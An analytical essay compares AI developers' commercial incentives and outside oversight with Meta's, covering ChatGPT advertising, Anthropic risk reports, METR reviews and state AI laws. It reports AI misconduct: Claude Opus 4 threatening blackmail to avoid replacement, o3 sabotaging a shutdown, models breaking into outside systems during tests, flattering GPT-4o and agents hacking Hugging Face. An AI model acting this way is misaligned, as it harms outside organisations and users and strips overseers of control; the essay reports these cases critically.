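A subscription removes the link between time spent and revenue that shaped Facebook's feed. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the developer one cent. If she sends 200 messages, the developer keeps $18, and if she sends 1,500, it keeps $5. But the developer also needs her to renew, and someone who depends on a chatbot is unlikely to cancel. Subscriptions therefore give a developer little reason to lengthen conversations but a strong reason to please people, and training on users' approval helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

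Businesses often pay by how much they use a model, so developers do earn more from heavier use. But businesses also check the model's work, and a bank that finds invented figures in its reports can switch suppliers, so the developer soon loses money over that kind of error. This pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on the business's own customers, as it did with Replika, which used OpenAI's technology to build AI companions. Developers may also see less of this harm. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues noted that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people using the company's own app but not those using its models through other businesses.

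Advertising creates the incentives most like Facebook's. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

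The last figure is extrapolated from a shopping peak and may not hold. Even if it does, ChatGPT's adverts will earn $750 million a quarter, about 1.2% of what Meta's adverts earned in the third quarter of 2026. But the business is growing quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 within a few months.

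OpenAI selects adverts separately from the system that writes answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable adverts, but a fault in the advertising service does not delay the reply. The separation should make it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer. It does not remove the incentive to keep people using the product, which Facebook had even though advertisers had no say in what users' friends posted. If adverts become a large part of OpenAI's income, longer conversations will be worth more to it, at least with the users who see adverts.

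The analogy with Meta is quite strong for free chatbots with adverts, weaker for paid subscriptions, and weakest for models sold to businesses that can check the results.

### Which fixes customers want

Many safety fixes make an AI model more useful. A programmer wants an assistant that doesn't invent test results or delete files it was told to keep, so a developer can expect to win customers by fixing those faults. Facebook had such fixes too, such as filtering spam, but its managers hesitated over changes that reduced engagement. AI developers face some similar choices. After OpenAI made ChatGPT safer for people in distress, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model was not connecting with users. Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons do nothing for almost all customers and may block some legitimate biologists.

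Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites these filters as evidence that his company accepts such costs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Amodei also cites delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed decisions that pointed the other way, including heavy spending to speed up AI research. He also cited a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

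Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases. But the filters and the delay count against the idea that AI developers never give up revenue for safety. The dropped commitment is good evidence for the analogy with social media companies, because Anthropic had promised to bear a cost whatever its rivals did and then withdrew the promise.

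The loss was mainly one of speed, which may matter more to an AI developer than engagement does. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He worked at one of these companies, but he doesn't describe a specific fix that managers rejected for this reason. Meta's critics can cite dozens of such decisions, largely because leaks and lawsuits exposed them.

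### Who notices the harm and who can object

A chatbot's role in a harm is often easier to establish than Instagram's because the developer has a record of what the chatbot wrote, although someone still has to search the logs for it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Collecting transcripts for outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped the company find the fourth in August, seven months after it happened in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as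 serious.

The organisations whose systems the models entered had little commercial power over Anthropic. A customer who gets bad answers can switch to another chatbot, but the victim of a break-in may not be a customer. Facebook had a similarly weak commercial incentive to prevent harm in Myanmar, where posts could endanger Rohingya who had never used the platform.

Employees may have more influence at AI developers than Facebook's researchers had, because many of them share the critics' fears. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. But he adds that safety researchers feel trapped, because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they leave. An executive who knows this has less reason to fear that the researchers will resign.

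AI developers also release products quickly, so they can deliver safety fixes sooner but have less time to test each model. After a researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private, Meta took five years to do it, while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default less than four months after the flattering update. By the time researchers finish a long study of how one model affects its users, most of those users may have moved on to another.

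### The case for optimism

AI developers have accepted outside scrutiny much earlier in their history than Facebook did. Facebook launched in 2004, and the European Union's requirement for annual audits first applied to it in 2023. California's SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish their safety policies, took effect in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's launch.

Some developers had already gone further voluntarily. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally, and METR published the results in its *Frontier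 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic has also published bad news about itself. In its August 2026 report, it raised one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Facebook, by contrast, published its slides about teenagers only after they had leaked.

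Outsiders can also test an AI model by using it. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an independent group, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. Outsiders would have had to build special tools to run a comparable test of Facebook's feed. But using a model doesn't show outsiders how it affects other people, because the developer holds those people's conversations with it.

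### What developers choose to publish

The reaction to one of Anthropic's tests shows how openness can hurt a company. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model was given access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it often threatened to reveal the affair.

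In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) describes headlines that an Anthropic model "will scheme" and complaints on social media about another test, in which the model reported users to the authorities. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman thought this reaction could make other companies less open.

There is little evidence for that fear. Goldman notes that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it did not need a report because it was not a "frontier" model. But both events came before the backlash, and Anthropic went on to publish longer reports. The two lapses do show how easily a company can delay or skip a voluntary report.

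Selective publication is a more serious problem. The blackmail victim was fictional, so nobody could sue over the result. A study showing that a chatbot made its users ill would put the developer at far greater legal risk. In *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly reports concern that this risk will discourage such research. A company can therefore be open about how its models behave in tests and still withhold what it knows about its users. The optimist's best examples are mostly about tests and security incidents, while most of the leaked Facebook research was about users.

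### What METR's reviews found

Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they see information that the public does not. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

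The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

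Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. The examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not reverse the reviewers' conclusion that the overall risk was low, but it changed their reasons for it. Someone with only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while overestimating how much the monitoring reduced the risk.

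The review was fairly lightweight because the reviewers relied on the report alone. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November, but readers got less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow a race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

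In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had stated in the public report that AI made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two, much as Facebook had published its figure for severe problematic use and omitted the one for milder problems.

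In an earlier review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it has close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties and says it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees.

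Gyges is right that a bank supervisor has legal powers that METR lacks. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because the group has repeatedly published findings that embarrass Anthropic. But its ties could still affect which questions it asks or how hard it pushes, and readers could not easily tell. Facebook's researchers were often candid too, but executives could reject their advice. METR can at least publish some of its criticism.

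### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to make some disclosures. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and deadlines for New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit rule.

| Law | In force from | Disclosure | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
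| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework; critical incidents reported within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework; critical incidents reported within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties | Every year from 2028 |

California also protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York and Illinois already had general laws protecting employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

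If these laws had covered social media, they would still have missed most of Meta's failures, because lawmakers wrote them to prevent disasters. In California, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Poor body image and emotional dependence don't qualify, however many people they affect. Facebook could still have ended Project Mercury, its deactivation study, as it did. The definition doesn't cover the ranking of posts, so it would have excluded even the violence in Myanmar.

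The same duties would have caught more if they had applied to ordinary harms:

- **California's whistleblower rule** would have helped the virtual-reality researchers who said lawyers had restricted their work. It would have done less for Haugen, who copied research from outside her own job and gave it to a newspaper.
- **New York's deadline** would have required Meta to report quickly in February 2022, when employees found that half of message requests to teenagers still came from adults.
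- **An Illinois auditor** might have found that fault earlier by checking whether the block worked as Meta had announced.

None of these duties would have made Zuckerberg ban cosmetic surgery filters or launch private accounts in 2020. A company can publish a weak policy, follow it and pass an audit. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

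Other laws address some of the harm to users. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But no state requires developers to measure emotional dependence as carefully as they measure use.

Federal law could also override the state rules. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. Yet Mowshowitz reports that the company later shared with Congress a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Meta similarly asked for rules that would bind its rivals too, so a developer's support for regulation has to be judged by the specific rules it supports.

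### Harms that cannot be undone

Meta settled with the states nearly five years after the first Facebook Files articles. Whether AI developers can safely repeat that sequence depends on how the harm occurs.

Suppose a chatbot feature harms 1,000 people a month. If a lawsuit ends it after five years, it will have harmed 60,000 people. A rule that cut the delay to six months would have spared 54,000 of them. Now suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that harms 60,000 people in a single outbreak. Correcting the model afterwards spares none of them, whether it takes six months or five years, although it may prevent another outbreak.

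Slow harms can be permanent for the people who suffer them. Nobody can undo a suicide, or the killing of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia after posts on Facebook had accused him of links to rebels. With a slow harm, though, a company can still protect most of the people who would be hurt later by changing its product. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it ran on the company's own servers, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

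Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent against very large disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most a fifth of that amount. They have too little financial reason to prevent the disaster, even if they are certain a court would hold the company liable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of AI separately. The company considers its safeguards likely to prevent either kind of catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is pervasive and unknown to the company. The report also warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. If they do, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to later ones, as OpenAI accepts in its argument for iterative deployment.

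Small accidents may still give warning of larger ones. Benton cites the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. Developers can learn a lot from such cases if they find them quickly, but Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in quickly. Developers also cannot count on a small accident coming first. When a model could cause harm that is both sudden and irreversible, someone with the power to delay it has to examine it before the developer deploys it, even internally.
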